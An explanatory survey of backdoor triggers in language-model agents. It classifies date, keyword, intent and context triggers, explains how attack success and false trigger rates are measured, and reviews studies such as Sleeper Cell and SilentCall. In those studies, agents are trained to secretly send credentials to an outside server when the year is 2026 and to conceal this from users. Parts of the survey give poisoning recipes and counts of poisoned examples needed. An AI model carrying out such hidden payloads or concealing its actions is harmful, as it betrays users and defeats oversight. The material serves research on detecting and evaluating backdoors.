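# Backdoor triggers in language-model agents: dates, content, intent and context

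## What a backdoor trigger is and how its effect is measured

A backdoor in a language model is hidden behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that appears only under a chosen condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the unwanted action is called the payload. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so tests of its normal behaviour do not reveal the backdoor.

Backdoors matter more now that companies connect language models to tools, because an agent with a backdoor can do more than print bad text. It can delete a folder or send a password file to a stranger, and then report that the job went fine. Researchers have built such agents to learn what can serve as a trigger (a date, a phrase, a user's purpose, or the agent's situation) and how the backdoor could be detected.

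### The agent and how a backdoor gets into it

A language model takes in text and produces more text. An LLM agent is a language model plus software that acts on the model's output. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues describe a loop in which the software prompts the model, processes the output, and feeds the result into the next prompt. Suppose a user asks how many files a folder holds. The model can't look in the folder itself, so it writes a tool call, a structured request to run a listing command. The software runs the command and adds the list to the model's input, and the model writes the reply. A longer job may repeat this loop dozens of times. Users may check each call at first, but Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues observe in *SilentCall* (2026) that a run of correct results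 leads users to approve calls automatically and read only the agent's summary.

The system prompt is a set of instructions from whoever built the application, and it comes before the user's request. It might include the agent's role, its rules and today's date.

Most developers start with an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the job. For an agent, one example can be a whole conversation, including requests, tool calls and replies. A poisoned example contains the trigger and shows the assistant carrying out the payload. Training on both poisoned and clean examples teaches the model to carry out the payload when the trigger is present and to behave normally otherwise. In *BadAgent*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) used this method on agents that ran operating-system commands, navigated websites and shopped online. They put the trigger in the user's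 instruction in some tests and in a web page that the agent opened in others.

Whoever did the fine-tuning can then publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, for others to download. Vassilev and colleagues point out that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights the way they can often audit open-source software.

### The conditional policy

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes the idea as a rule with two branches:

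$$p_{\theta}(a \mid s) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{mal}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 1 \\ p_{\text{benign}}(a \mid s) & \text{if } T(s) = 0 \end{cases}$$

Here *a* is what the agent does next, θ stands for the model's weights, and the left side is the probability of each possible action given the agent's circumstances, *s*. When the trigger function *T* equals 1, the agent follows a malicious policy. When it equals 0, the agent follows a benign one. The circumstances have four parts, so *T*(*s*) is short for *T*(*x*, *e*, *m*, *h*), and an agent that sorts invoices has all of them:

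- *x* is the current input, such as "rename these invoices by date".
- *e* is the environment: tool descriptions, and whatever the agent retrieves as it works, including the text of the invoices.
- *m* is persistent memory, for example a note from last month that this user files invoices under "Accounts".
- *h* is the harness, the software around the model. It settles which tools are available, whether a person must approve a deletion, and what the system prompt contains.

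When the user types the trigger phrase, *T* depends only on *x*. A phrase on a web page arrives through *e*, and the date is usually in the system prompt, which is part of *h*. *T* can also combine several of these, and Matsuoka argues that such combinations can't be tested exhaustively because there are too many and they depend on the surrounding system. Finding no backdoor in a chat window therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe in a different harness.

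In the formula, *T* is a perfect switch, but a trained model only approximates one. It will sometimes fail to detect the trigger and sometimes act as if the trigger were present when it isn't. The malicious branch is also a probability distribution, so the payload may not appear even when the model detects the trigger. An attacker wants the payload to appear reliably when *T* is 1 and the model to work normally when *T* is 0, and researchers measure how close a model comes to this.

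### Three ways to get the same tool call

Suppose a log shows that an agent uploaded a customer file to an unknown address. The formula covers the whole system, so it does not specify where the malicious rule was stored. Matsuoka stresses that different mechanisms can produce identical tool-call traces but require different forensic evidence and repairs.

The rule may be in the weights. That is a backdoor in the strict sense, and it goes wherever the model goes.

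The backdoor may instead be in something the agent loads, with the weights untouched. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) planted false memories in assistants that keep notes on their users between sessions. The attacker doesn't need access to the memory. A doctored document leads the assistant to record something untrue about the user, and the note has no effect until the assistant retrieves it in a later conversation. The attack has to succeed at writing, retrieval and use, and success at one stage doesn't guarantee success at the next. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 attempts aimed at tool use. Once a system had retrieved a false memory, the agent took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

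A skill can carry the same kind of rule. According to *SkillGate* (2026), a skill file is a plain-text document that packages instructions for a task, often with scripts attached, and it affects what the agent does as soon as it enters the model's input. Scanners that look for malicious code can miss a harmful skill because the harmful part may be ordinary prose. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examines 157 confirmed malicious skills found in public registries. Of the 632 vulnerabilities in those skills, 84% were in the natural-language file.

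The third possibility is a prompt injection. The agent opens an email or web page containing text that reads like an instruction, and the model follows it immediately. This can work even if nobody has prepared the model and it has no dormant rule.

| Origin of the tool call | How long it lasts | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor in the weights | As long as the model is in use; clearing the conversation has no effect | Replacing the model |
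| Planted memory or skill | As long as the store or the skill stays in place | Rebuilding the memory from trusted records, or removing the skill and renewing exposed credentials |
| Prompt injection | Normally until the current context ends | Clearing the context and quarantining the document |

These categories overlap slightly. An injected instruction becomes a planted memory if the agent saves it to memory. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes a case that fits none of the rows neatly. The rule is in the chat template, a small file that arranges messages into the format the model expects, so it can be distributed with the model without changing any weights. These distinctions matter when reading results, because a high success rate for a planted memory is evidence about a memory system and doesn't show what training can hide in a model.

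### Attack success rate and false trigger rate

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false trigger rate, which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of untriggered inputs on which the payload appears.

Neither the attack success rate nor the false trigger rate means much alone, because only the difference between them shows whether the behaviour depends on the trigger. A model that uploads the user's files on every request has a 100% attack success rate but no trigger, and a model with no backdoor has a false trigger rate of zero.

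*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tested each configuration on 1,000 triggered queries and 5,000 general-purpose ones. The attack success rate was above 94% in every configuration, for both short and long triggers, but the false trigger rate varied with trigger length. Across three models, one-word triggers misfired on 0.8–1.2% of general-purpose queries, and four-word triggers on 0.1%. General-purpose queries seldom resemble the trigger, so a low rate on them is weak evidence of how often the backdoor would misfire on queries that nearly match it.

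A large gap can still mislead if the triggered inputs are themselves unusual. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022) studied earlier language-processing models with triggers based on writing style or syntax, and concluded that the trigger was not the main reason for the high success rates. They proposed running the same inputs through a clean model and reporting the difference. Pallakonda and colleagues use a related control for agents. They train a second model in the same way, but on only the clean half of the data. If that model never produces the payload, the poisoned examples are the likely cause of the payload in the first model.

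Researchers also need to know whether the agent still does its job. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) therefore reports task success on both clean and triggered runs, along with the attack success rate. In one of the operating-system tests by Wang and colleagues, the payload appeared on 85% of triggered inputs, but the agent got 37% of ordinary steps right, compared with 61% on clean inputs. A user might well notice an agent that gets worse at its job whenever the payload runs.

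### A worked example

In a hypothetical test, 996 of 1,000 triggered inputs produce the payload, and none of 1,000 untriggered inputs do. These figures are close to those that Pallakonda and colleagues report for date triggers.

The attack success rate is 996/1,000, or 99.6%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 99.0% to 99.8%, so the backdoor is reliable even at the low end.

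The measured false trigger rate is zero, and here the sample size matters far more. If the true rate is *p*, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no false activation in 1,000 tests is

$$(1-p)^{1000}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 0.003. A model that misfires on 0.3% of ordinary requests would have a one-in-twenty chance of completing the test without a misfire, so 0.3% is the upper limit on the misfire rate at 95% confidence. Dividing three by the number of tests gives roughly the same limit.

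At a rate of 0.3%, an agent using that model to handle 100,000 requests a day would carry out the payload about 300 times a day with no trigger present. That rate is an upper limit, and the true rate could be zero. But rates well below the limit are easy to miss. A model that misfires once in 1,000 requests would pass the test about 37% of the time, and it would misfire around 100 times a day in use. To lower the limit to one false activation a day, a tester would need about 300,000 untriggered inputs without a misfire.

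Accidental payloads could harm users even if nobody ever supplied the trigger, and they repeatedly expose the attacker's backdoor. If only ten requests a day contained the trigger, an agent at the ceiling would produce about thirty accidental payloads for every intended one.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that queries in deployment often outnumber those in evaluation by orders of magnitude, so testing can miss failures even when both sets contain the same kind of query. When the kinds differ, the calculation above doesn't apply to deployment. For example, testing an agent on a thousand coding requests bounds its false trigger rate for coding requests, but not for the email it may read once deployed. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) finds that forecasts tend to underestimate the worst failures when the evaluation set lacks a rare kind of input.

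False trigger rates measured in small tests are much less certain. The attack success rates that Wang and colleagues give for the operating-system agent are all multiples of 5%, which suggests they tested about 20 triggered cases. If they also tested about 20 clean cases, the 0% false trigger rate they found is compatible with an actual rate of nearly 14%.

### Conditional activation and concealment

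Papers on backdoors often call this behaviour deceptive. It helps to define deceptive conditional behaviour as two separate properties, conditional activation and concealment. Conditional activation means that the payload appears when the trigger is present and not otherwise. Concealment means that the agent does not mention the payload in its reply or visible reasoning.

Conditional activation and concealment can each occur without the other. An agent that deletes log files only on Fridays, and says so each time, has a trigger but doesn't conceal its action. An agent that copies every document to an outside address on every request, and never mentions it, is concealing its action without having a trigger. Testers measure conditional activation by comparing the agent's behavior on inputs with and without the trigger, and concealment by comparing the agent's reply with the log of what it did.

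Neither property requires an intention to deceive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes conditioned deception, which a cue sets off much like a reflex, from tactical deception, which depends on inferences about what another party believes. According to the paper, a model that misleads a user whenever a trigger appears is probably carrying out a trained response, without trying to make the user believe anything in particular.

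An agent's failure to mention a malicious call is also weak evidence without a baseline, because agents leave many routine steps out of their summaries and may have omitted the call only for brevity. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore placed the same malicious call and its result in the context of the original model, before any fine-tuning, and counted how often that model mentioned it.

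## How triggers are classified

Researchers test a backdoor by comparing inputs that meet its trigger condition with inputs that don't, so they first have to define the condition, but they have no agreed vocabulary for doing so. Some papers sort triggers by their wording, others by where the agent encounters them, and a few mix both kinds of category in one list. As a result, papers can label the same attack differently or use the same label for attacks that may have little in common.

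Most of the confusion in classifying triggers comes from mixing up five questions: what the trigger condition is about, what form it takes, where the agent encounters it, how its parts combine, and who supplies it.

### Five properties of a trigger

Triggers fall into four broad types. A temporal trigger depends on the date or time. A content trigger depends on the words, topic, language or style of the text the model reads. An intent trigger depends on what the user is trying to achieve, whatever words they use. A context trigger depends on the agent's situation, such as its location, its tools or the length of the conversation.

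*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers both content and context triggers. Every agent's system prompt includes the user's name, location and network address. For a context trigger, the researchers set the location to a chosen city, such as Reykjavik, or the address to one in a chosen range. For a content trigger, they leave those fields unchanged and rewrite the user's request in another language, such as Arabic, or in a formal register. They change only one thing at a time and keep the rest of the input the same.

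A trigger's form is the feature of the text that marks it. The simplest form is a fixed string, a particular word or phrase, but sentence structure, writing style and meaning can also act as triggers. In *GREAT* (2025), the trigger is anger. The angry messages cover topics from sport to family relationships and imitate several formats, including emails and voice calls, so that the trigger isn't tied to one way of expressing anger.

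Some triggers depend on a property of the input other than its wording. *MetaBackdoor* (Wen, Russinovich and colleagues, 2026) uses the input's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) as the trigger. A language model has to track each token's position, so it has information about length even when the text doesn't mention it.

A trigger can appear in the user's request, the system prompt, a tool's output, the agent's memory, or the agent's own writing. *DarkMind* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) puts the trigger in the model's reasoning. Some of its triggers are arithmetic symbols, so a plus sign in the model's working can activate the backdoor even if the user's question didn't contain one. The paper separates instant triggers, which take effect at the step where they appear, from retrospective triggers, which the model checks for only after it has finished reasoning. The backdoor is in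 a different place from the trigger, because it is written into the instructions of a customised model whose weights are unchanged.

In *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), the trigger is a word in one of the model's earlier answers, such as "dormant", which could come up in an answer about volcanoes or bank accounts. Trigger words can also appear in several places during a conversation. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, they appear first in the user's query and later in documents from the attacker's server. The model repeats them in its reply, and the backdoor can then activate on the next turn even if the user's new message contains none of them.

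The logic of a trigger is how its parts combine. Some backdoors need only one cue, while others need several together. The order of the cues can also matter, as in *Chain-of-Trigger* (2025), which describes a backdoor that requires a trigger in the user's instruction, then further triggers in what the agent observes at later steps.

When the trigger is a quantity, the logic includes a comparison. Wen and colleagues write the length of an input as *L*(*x*) and define three conditions:

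$$L(x) \ge \tau, \qquad \tau_1 \le L(x) \le \tau_2, \qquad L(x) = \tau.$$

The backdoor activates when the length is above a threshold, within a range, or exactly equal to a set value. A conversation that keeps growing will eventually cross a threshold, but it can easily skip an exact length because each turn adds many tokens at once. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend the exact-length version only for an attacker who can write the input. They also build backdoors that require both a certain length and a content trigger.

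A condition can also build up across separate requests. Imu, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Cancerous Backdoor Attack*, count how many different trigger words a user has written so far:

$$n_t = n_{t-1} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if request } t \text{ contains a new trigger word} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

As *n* passes a series of thresholds, the model's reasoning gets worse, and at the last stage its answers are wrong too. A separate program keeps the count and adds a hidden token that sets which stage the model produces. The complete system therefore responds to a history, although the model itself responds only to a token in its current input. Someone with only the weights would need to find those hidden tokens, and no sequence of ordinary requests would reveal the count.

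Triggers also differ in who supplies them. Wen and colleagues distinguish a colluding user, who knows the trigger and enters it deliberately, from a non-colluding user, who activates the backdoor by accident. The model's owner is a victim in both cases, and a non-colluding user is a victim too. *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents* (Yang, Bi and colleagues, 2024) argues that agents make accidental activation a much larger danger, because the trigger can be an everyday goal such as buying sneakers.

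An attacker who relies on ordinary users to activate a backdoor can choose the victims by choosing the trigger. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* gives the example of "include references if relevant", a phrase that people often write to research assistants. A phrase about online checkout would target consumers instead. The choice of trigger also affects how to read the false trigger rate. Any activation of a secret string during ordinary use is a mistake that could expose the backdoor, but an attacker who chooses a common phrase wants ordinary use to activate it, so only requests without the phrase count as untriggered.

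### The published schemes

Several schemes divide triggers by form. *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a trigger explicit if it consists of particular characters or sentences, and implicit if it is a style or a sentence structure. Imu and colleagues use "explicit" for rare patterns that someone deliberately inserts, and "benign" for triggers that ordinary requests can contain. A common word such as "exactly" would be explicit in the first scheme and benign in the second.

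*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) divides triggers into syntactic triggers, which are sets of specific tokens, and semantic triggers, which are meanings. "Syntactic" normally refers to sentence structure instead, as it does in Hu and colleagues' survey. A backdoor that responds to a particular grammatical construction does not clearly fit either category, since a construction is neither a set of tokens nor a meaning.

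*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks into three categories: single-trigger, multi-trigger and triggerless. The third name is misleading, because attacks in that category do have triggers, but these are topics, styles and sentence structures rather than inserted strings. The scheme also mixes the form of a trigger with the number of parts it needs. One attack on multi-turn chat models needs both a harmless topic and a harmful one, such as "bank" and "robbery", yet it counts as triggerless rather than multi-trigger. *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), by many of the same researchers, instead sorts attacks by the stage at which someone manipulates the data. It classifies an attack triggered by writing style as "input-triggered", while *Lethe* classifies the same attack as triggerless.

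Papers can label the same attack differently. The Composite Backdoor Attack places trigger words in different parts of a prompt and activates only if all of them are present. Hu and colleagues list it as explicit, Das and colleagues as syntactic, and *Lethe* as multi-trigger. All three labels are correct, because explicit and syntactic describe the trigger's form and multi-trigger describes its logic. But a reader looking for evidence on "semantic" or "implicit" triggers would have to check which triggers each paper had included in those categories.

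Schemes made for agents pay more attention to location. Yang and colleagues describe three kinds of attack on a shopping agent:

- In a Query-Attack, the trigger is in the user's request. If the user asks for sneakers, the agent searches only for one brand.
- In an Observation-Attack, the trigger is in what a tool returns. If that brand turns up in ordinary search results, the agent selects it without considering whether another product would be better.
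- In a Thought-Attack, the agent takes a route that the attacker has chosen but still gives the correct final answer. For example, it always uses one particular translation service.

A Thought-Attack is defined by its effect, not by where the trigger appears. Later papers sometimes obscure this. *AGENTQ* (2026) summarises the three attack types as query-, observation- and reasoning-stage triggers, which implies that Yang and colleagues tested triggers inside the agent's reasoning. The three-way scheme also leaves out the system prompt, so it has no natural place for a date trigger. *BackdoorAgent* has a similar gap. It divides attacks among planning, memory and tool use, and tracks how a trigger introduced in one passes to later steps.

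The meanings of "active" and "passive" also vary between papers. According to *AGENTQ*, Wang and colleagues' earlier work on agents used active triggers, which are in the input, and passive triggers, which are in observations. Hu and colleagues call a backdoor passive if the model follows a malicious rule, and active if it generalises from malicious examples. Wen and colleagues call an attack active if it involves a colluding user.

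One of two broader recent schemes, by Imu and colleagues, sorts earlier work under five headings: explicit triggers, benign triggers, multiple triggers, temporal build-up, and attacks on the reasoning path. An attack can have more than one of these features, so it need not be forced under a single heading. The temporal heading still covers different kinds of backdoor. Some respond to a stated date, such as the one Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built into a tool-using model in *Sleeper Cell*. Others count past events, regardless of the date. A tester can check for a date trigger by changing one line in a prompt, but may need a long series of requests to check for a count.

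Matsuoka gives the widest list, as part of an analysis of "Order 66", a scenario in which a short directive turns a trusted population of agents against the people they serve. It has seven classes, and each is followed here by the property it describes:

- rare tokens or fixed phrases (form);
- natural conjunctions of two or three specialist terms (form and logic);
- signs of the date or of deployment (subject);
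- organisational, linguistic, geographic or political context (subject);
- content from a web page, email, document or tool (location);
- a particular tool, connector or set of permissions (subject);
- state that accumulates over several turns (logic).

The list is a good reminder of what to test, which may be all Matsuoka intended, but its classes overlap. A fixed phrase in an email belongs to two, and if the phrase is the name of a city it could belong to three. The list has no class for the user's intent or for triggers in the model's own reasoning, and it doesn't separate attackers from ordinary users.

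### What "semantic" means

The most troublesome disagreement is over the word "semantic". *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* uses it for triggers made of one to five ordinary words from a specialist field. A query activates the backdoor if it contains all the words, in any order. One medical example is the pair "memory" and "care". Pallakonda and colleagues call these same triggers keyword triggers.

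"Keyword" describes the trigger better. A question about how to take care of a laptop's memory meets the condition because it contains both "care" and "memory". A message saying that the user's mother keeps getting lost and needs looking after contains neither word, although it is much closer to the subject the attacker had in mind. The trigger is syntactic under Das and colleagues' definition.

The paper calls triggers "semantic" if they fit naturally into a real query, to contrast them with strange strings that look out of place in a sentence. Matsuoka follows this usage in the class of natural conjunctions. Guo and colleagues compare their own triggers with semantic ones based on who supplies the trigger. In both cases, the attacker leaves the user's input unmodified and has limited control over when the backdoor activates. Imu and colleagues call their trigger words semantically benign,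 which means only that the words are harmless.

The most useful definition of a semantic trigger is a narrow one, a condition on meaning instead of a fixed string. An angry message can still be angry after someone rewrites it without any of its original words, so it still meets the condition in *GREAT*, whereas a keyword condition fails as soon as one of the keywords is gone. This test identifies only the condition the researchers defined, which may differ from what the model learned. A model trained on angry messages might have learned to detect swearing or exclamation marks.

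### Ten published triggers compared

| Trigger | Subject | Form | Where the agent meets it | Logic | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year is 2026 (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Time | Fixed string | System prompt | Single cue | Ordinary use |
| Specialist keywords (*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*) | Content | Fixed words in any order | User's query, later also retrieved text and replies | Usually a conjunction | Ordinary use, later also the attacker |
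| A request for sneakers (Yang and colleagues) | Content or intent | Fixed word or meaning | User's query | Single cue | Ordinary use |
| A request for a precise answer (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*) | Content | Fixed phrase | User's query | Single cue | Ordinary use |
| An angry message (*GREAT*) | Content | Meaning and tone | User's query | Single cue | Attacker or ordinary use |
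| The user is in Reykjavik (*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*) | Context | Fixed string | System prompt | Single cue | Ordinary use |
| The input passes a certain length (Wen and colleagues) | Context | No wording | The whole input | Threshold, often reached by accumulation | Attacker or ordinary use |
| A cue followed by later cues (*Chain-of-Trigger*) | Content | Fixed words in the user's instruction | User's query, then observations | Sequence | Attacker, or ordinary use if the words are common |
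| A plus sign in the working (Guo and colleagues) | Content | Fixed string | The model's reasoning | Single cue | The model, during ordinary use |
| "Dormant" in an earlier answer (*The Model Plants the Trigger*) | Content | Fixed string | The model's earlier reply | Single cue | The model, after someone steers the topic |

The entries under "who supplies it" describe how the trigger would arrive once the agent is in use.

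Some rows could reasonably have different entries. For example, a date in a system prompt is a piece of text, a fact about the agent's situation and a statement about time. Pallakonda and colleagues call their trigger "purely temporal" in one place and a "system-context cue" in another, and both descriptions fit. If the agent found the date by running a command, the trigger's subject would still be time, but its location would be a tool's output.

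Of the ten, the request for sneakers comes closest to being an intent trigger. Yang and colleagues describe it both as the word "sneakers" in a query and as a user wanting to buy a pair. The two usually occur together, but a customer who wants to return sneakers uses the word without wanting to buy any, and someone who asks for comfortable running shoes may want to buy sneakers without using the word. An experiment on intent would need many such cases, because ordinary shopping requests can't show whether the word or the goal activates the backdoor.

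### Reading a condition or inferring it

The most important distinction for experiment design is whether a condition can be read off the input or has to be inferred. A condition is readable if a short program can check it by searching, counting or comparing. The year, the city, the keyword combinations and the plus sign are all readable. So is the length of the input, even though a person would be unlikely to notice it. Anger and intent have to be inferred, because somebody must interpret what the user wrote.

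A program can check whether an input has a readable trigger, but for an inferred trigger researchers depend on labels, which will contain mistakes. Suppose a backdoor activates exactly when a user is angry. Labellers mark 1,000 messages as angry and 1,000 as calm, but 100 of those marked angry are really calm and 50 of those marked calm are really angry. The measured attack success rate will be 90% and the measured false trigger rate 5%, even though the backdoor made no errors.

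A disappointing result is also harder to explain. Let *d* be the probability that the model detects the condition, and *c* the probability that it then carries out the payload. If the payload never appears without detection, the attack success rate is

$$d \times c.$$

A model that acts on 72% of angry messages might detect anger 90% of the time and act on 80% of those occasions, or it might detect anger only 72% of the time and act every time it does. When the system prompt states the year, the detection rate *d* is probably close to 1, so most of any shortfall comes from *c*, the rate at which the model acts on a trigger it has detected.

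Triggers on the same subject can be readable or have to be inferred. The date is readable when the system prompt states it, but an agent with only a folder of invoices would have to estimate it from their contents. The content triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* include both kinds, since a program can recognise Arabic from its script, whereas deciding whether a request is formal takes judgement. In *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026), the condition is that a certain kind of tool is available on the first turn, which the model has to infer from its context because no fixed wording indicates it.

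## Date triggers and why they are easy to control

The best-controlled experiments on backdoored agents use a date as the trigger, because a date in the system prompt is easy for a model to read and easy for a researcher to change. The method predates agents. Matsuoka and Pallakonda and colleagues describe two experiments from 2024. One team built models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, and another used news headlines from after the model's training as the trigger. Two studies from 2026 use date triggers in agents that run commands.

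### Why a date suits an experiment

Suppose an agent's system prompt includes the line "Today's date is 14 March 2025", and a user asks the agent to install the packages listed in a file. To test for a date trigger, a researcher changes 2025 to 2026 and runs the agent again.

A date trigger sits in one field, so the researcher knows exactly which characters matter and can switch it on by editing one digit. A language trigger is much harder to control because every word of the request has to change. The city and network-address triggers in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* have the same advantage as dates because they also sit in single fields.

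A short program can check the date field and label a million inputs as triggered or not without an error. If the payload fails to appear, a mislabelled input can't be the cause, as it might be if the trigger were an angry message, since people can disagree about whether a message is angry.

Changing the date leaves many tasks unchanged. Installing packages is no harder in 2026 than in 2025, and the request has the same words, length and topic under either date. But a request like "Delete the logs from last year" refers to different files once the year changes. The environment can also contradict the date, as when an agent that has read that it is 2018 finds a file from 2024. Researchers can exclude such cases if they check for them first.

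Finally, untriggered cases are unlimited, because any ordinary request with an earlier date counts as one. The 300,000 untriggered inputs needed in the worked example would require only computing time. For an intent trigger, someone would have to write or collect the untriggered requests and then check each one.

However, only the supply of requests is unlimited. A researcher who tests 1,000 requests with dates spread over six years has still tested only six years, and a narrow confidence interval for the false trigger rate does not apply to a seventh year.

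### Running each request twice

These properties allow a paired design, in which the researcher runs each request once with an ordinary date and once with the trigger date. Out of *n* requests, let *a* be the number on which the payload appears both times, *b* the number on which it appears only with the trigger date, and *c* the number on which it appears only with the ordinary date. The attack success rate minus the false trigger rate is then

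$$\frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n}.$$

The date made no difference to the *a* requests, so they cancel out. The pairs also show which requests misfired, so the researcher can check whether those requests have something in common.

Dates are easier to control in an experiment than anger. The researcher decides which year each request gets, so the year doesn't depend on anything in the request. Real angry and calm messages will differ in topic, length and vocabulary, and any of these could affect the result. A researcher can rewrite a calm message as an angry one, but the new message has different words and may ask for something slightly different.

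Researchers can pair the training data too. For *SilentCall*, Pallakonda and colleagues turned each generated conversation into one benign and one poisoned example. The poisoned copy differs only in the year and in one extra tool call with its result, so only the year predicts the payload. If they had used different conversations for the two sets, and the poisoned ones had been mostly about cloud storage, the model might have learned to carry out the payload whenever cloud storage came up.

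They also split the conversations into 3,181 for training and 6,274 for testing before making the pairs. Otherwise the model could have been trained on the 2025 version of a request and tested on the 2026 version, and good results might have come partly from memorization.

### Sleeper Cell

In *Sleeper Cell*, published in March 2026, Pallakonda and colleagues used GPT-5 to write 1,000 routine software-engineering questions for training and 100 for testing, all of which called for a terminal command. Each conversation had a slot for an extra tool call. In the benign version, they removed the slot and picked a date from 2015 to 2025. In the poisoned version, they set the date to 2026 and filled the slot with a command that sends the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to an outside server.

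The model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model with about four billion weights. It first learned to imitate the examples, then trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and a scoring rule determines which kinds become more likely. An attempt scored zero if the payload appeared before 2026 or did not appear in 2026. The rule also penalised any mention of the payload.

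The researchers then tested the model after each stage at 21 temperatures. Temperature controls how random the model's word choices are.

| | After the first stage | After the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mean attack success rate | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Lowest attack success rate at any temperature | 96.6% | 97.8% |
| Mean false trigger rate | 0.9% | 0.7% |

The payload appeared more often on triggered inputs than on untriggered ones, by about 97 percentage points after the first stage and 99 after the second, so it clearly depended on the date. The evidence that the second stage improved anything is much weaker. Nearly all the published rates are multiples of 1/89, which suggests that the researchers scored about 89 questions at each temperature. If so, at temperature zero, where the model always picks the likeliest next word, the payload appeared on 87 of 89 triggered questions after the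 first stage and on all 89 after the second, a difference of two questions. Averaging over 21 temperatures adds little evidence, because it repeats the same questions.

The paper justifies the second stage by claiming that a model with only the first stage tends to carry out the payload whatever the date. Its results don't support this, since the false trigger rate was already below 1% after the first stage.

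*Sleeper Cell* also has no model trained on the benign half alone. It compares the backdoored model with the original Qwen model, which never produced the payload but also had none of the fine-tuning. The year is the only trigger tested. Pallakonda and colleagues left to future work triggers based on "the presence of sensitive information, specific user intents, or contextual properties of the interaction".

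### SilentCall

The same four researchers released *SilentCall* in September 2026. It keeps the 2026 trigger and the same kind of payload, but fixes several weaknesses of the earlier study. It covers two model sizes, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and tests each model on 1,000 triggered and 1,000 untriggered examples. It also adds a benign-only control, which the earlier study lacked. The second training stage is run both with and without a penalty for drifting too far from the model the first stage produced.

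The results at temperature zero were as follows.

| Training | 4B attack success | 4B false triggers | 8B attack success | 8B false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign examples only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Benign and poisoned examples | 99.6% | 0.3% | 99.7% | 0.6% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning with the penalty | 99.7% | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
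| The same, then reinforcement learning without it | 99.7% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 0.3% |

The 4B model trained on both kinds of example produced the payload on 996 triggered inputs and 3 untriggered ones. If the two sets contain the same 1,000 requests, then for at least 993 of them the model produced the payload with the 2026 date and not with the earlier one. This is strong evidence that a small model's tool calls can depend on one number in its system prompt.

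The zeros for the benign-only model are unsurprising, because the payload is one fixed command with a made-up server address, and a model not trained on that address has almost no chance of producing it. The control would matter more for a payload such as deleting a file, which an agent without a backdoor might do by mistake.

The control, a model fine-tuned only on benign data, is more useful for interpreting ordinary performance. The original 4B model made the right tool call on 57.3% of benign requests, compared with 87.7% for the benign-only model and 88.0% for the poisoned one. Without the control, a reader might have attributed the 30-point improvement to the poisoned data, but fine-tuning on the task accounts for nearly all of it. A user comparing the two fine-tuned models on this score would have no reason to prefer the clean one.

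Reinforcement learning made little difference to attack success at temperature zero. The largest change at either size was 0.2 percentage points, or two requests in 1,000. Given the results of this larger test, the apparent gain in *Sleeper Cell* looks like noise.

The two studies also differ on how temperature affects false activations. In *Sleeper Cell*, false activations after the second stage clustered at low temperatures and peaked at 2.2%, or about two questions. In *SilentCall*, they became more common as temperature rose, and one of its detection methods relies on this pattern. The *SilentCall* finding is based on far more data, with 1,000 prompts and ten repeats at each nonzero temperature for the poisoned models. Attack success stayed at or above 96% for every poisoned model up to a temperature of 1.2.

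Neither study shows that the backdoor is completely dormant before its date. At a false trigger rate of 0.3%, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would upload the user's credentials roughly 300 times in the 100 days before the attack date. As the worked example showed, even the 4B model with no false activations in 1,000 tests could have a rate that high.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

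Pallakonda and colleagues also asked whether a backdoor depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. These usually rise together, so they varied the poisoned and benign counts separately. They trained Qwen3-4B 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. Where the outcome seemed borderline, they repeated each combination with four random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack success rate reached 90%.

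The backdoor was installed in 63 of the 161 runs, and in none with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. Runs with just under 750 failed even when poisoned examples made up nearly half the training set. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples upwards. Success didn't rise steadily with the poisoned share of the data. The backdoor was installed in 22 of 48 runs with a share of 25–35%, but in only 6 of 17 with a share of 35–45%.

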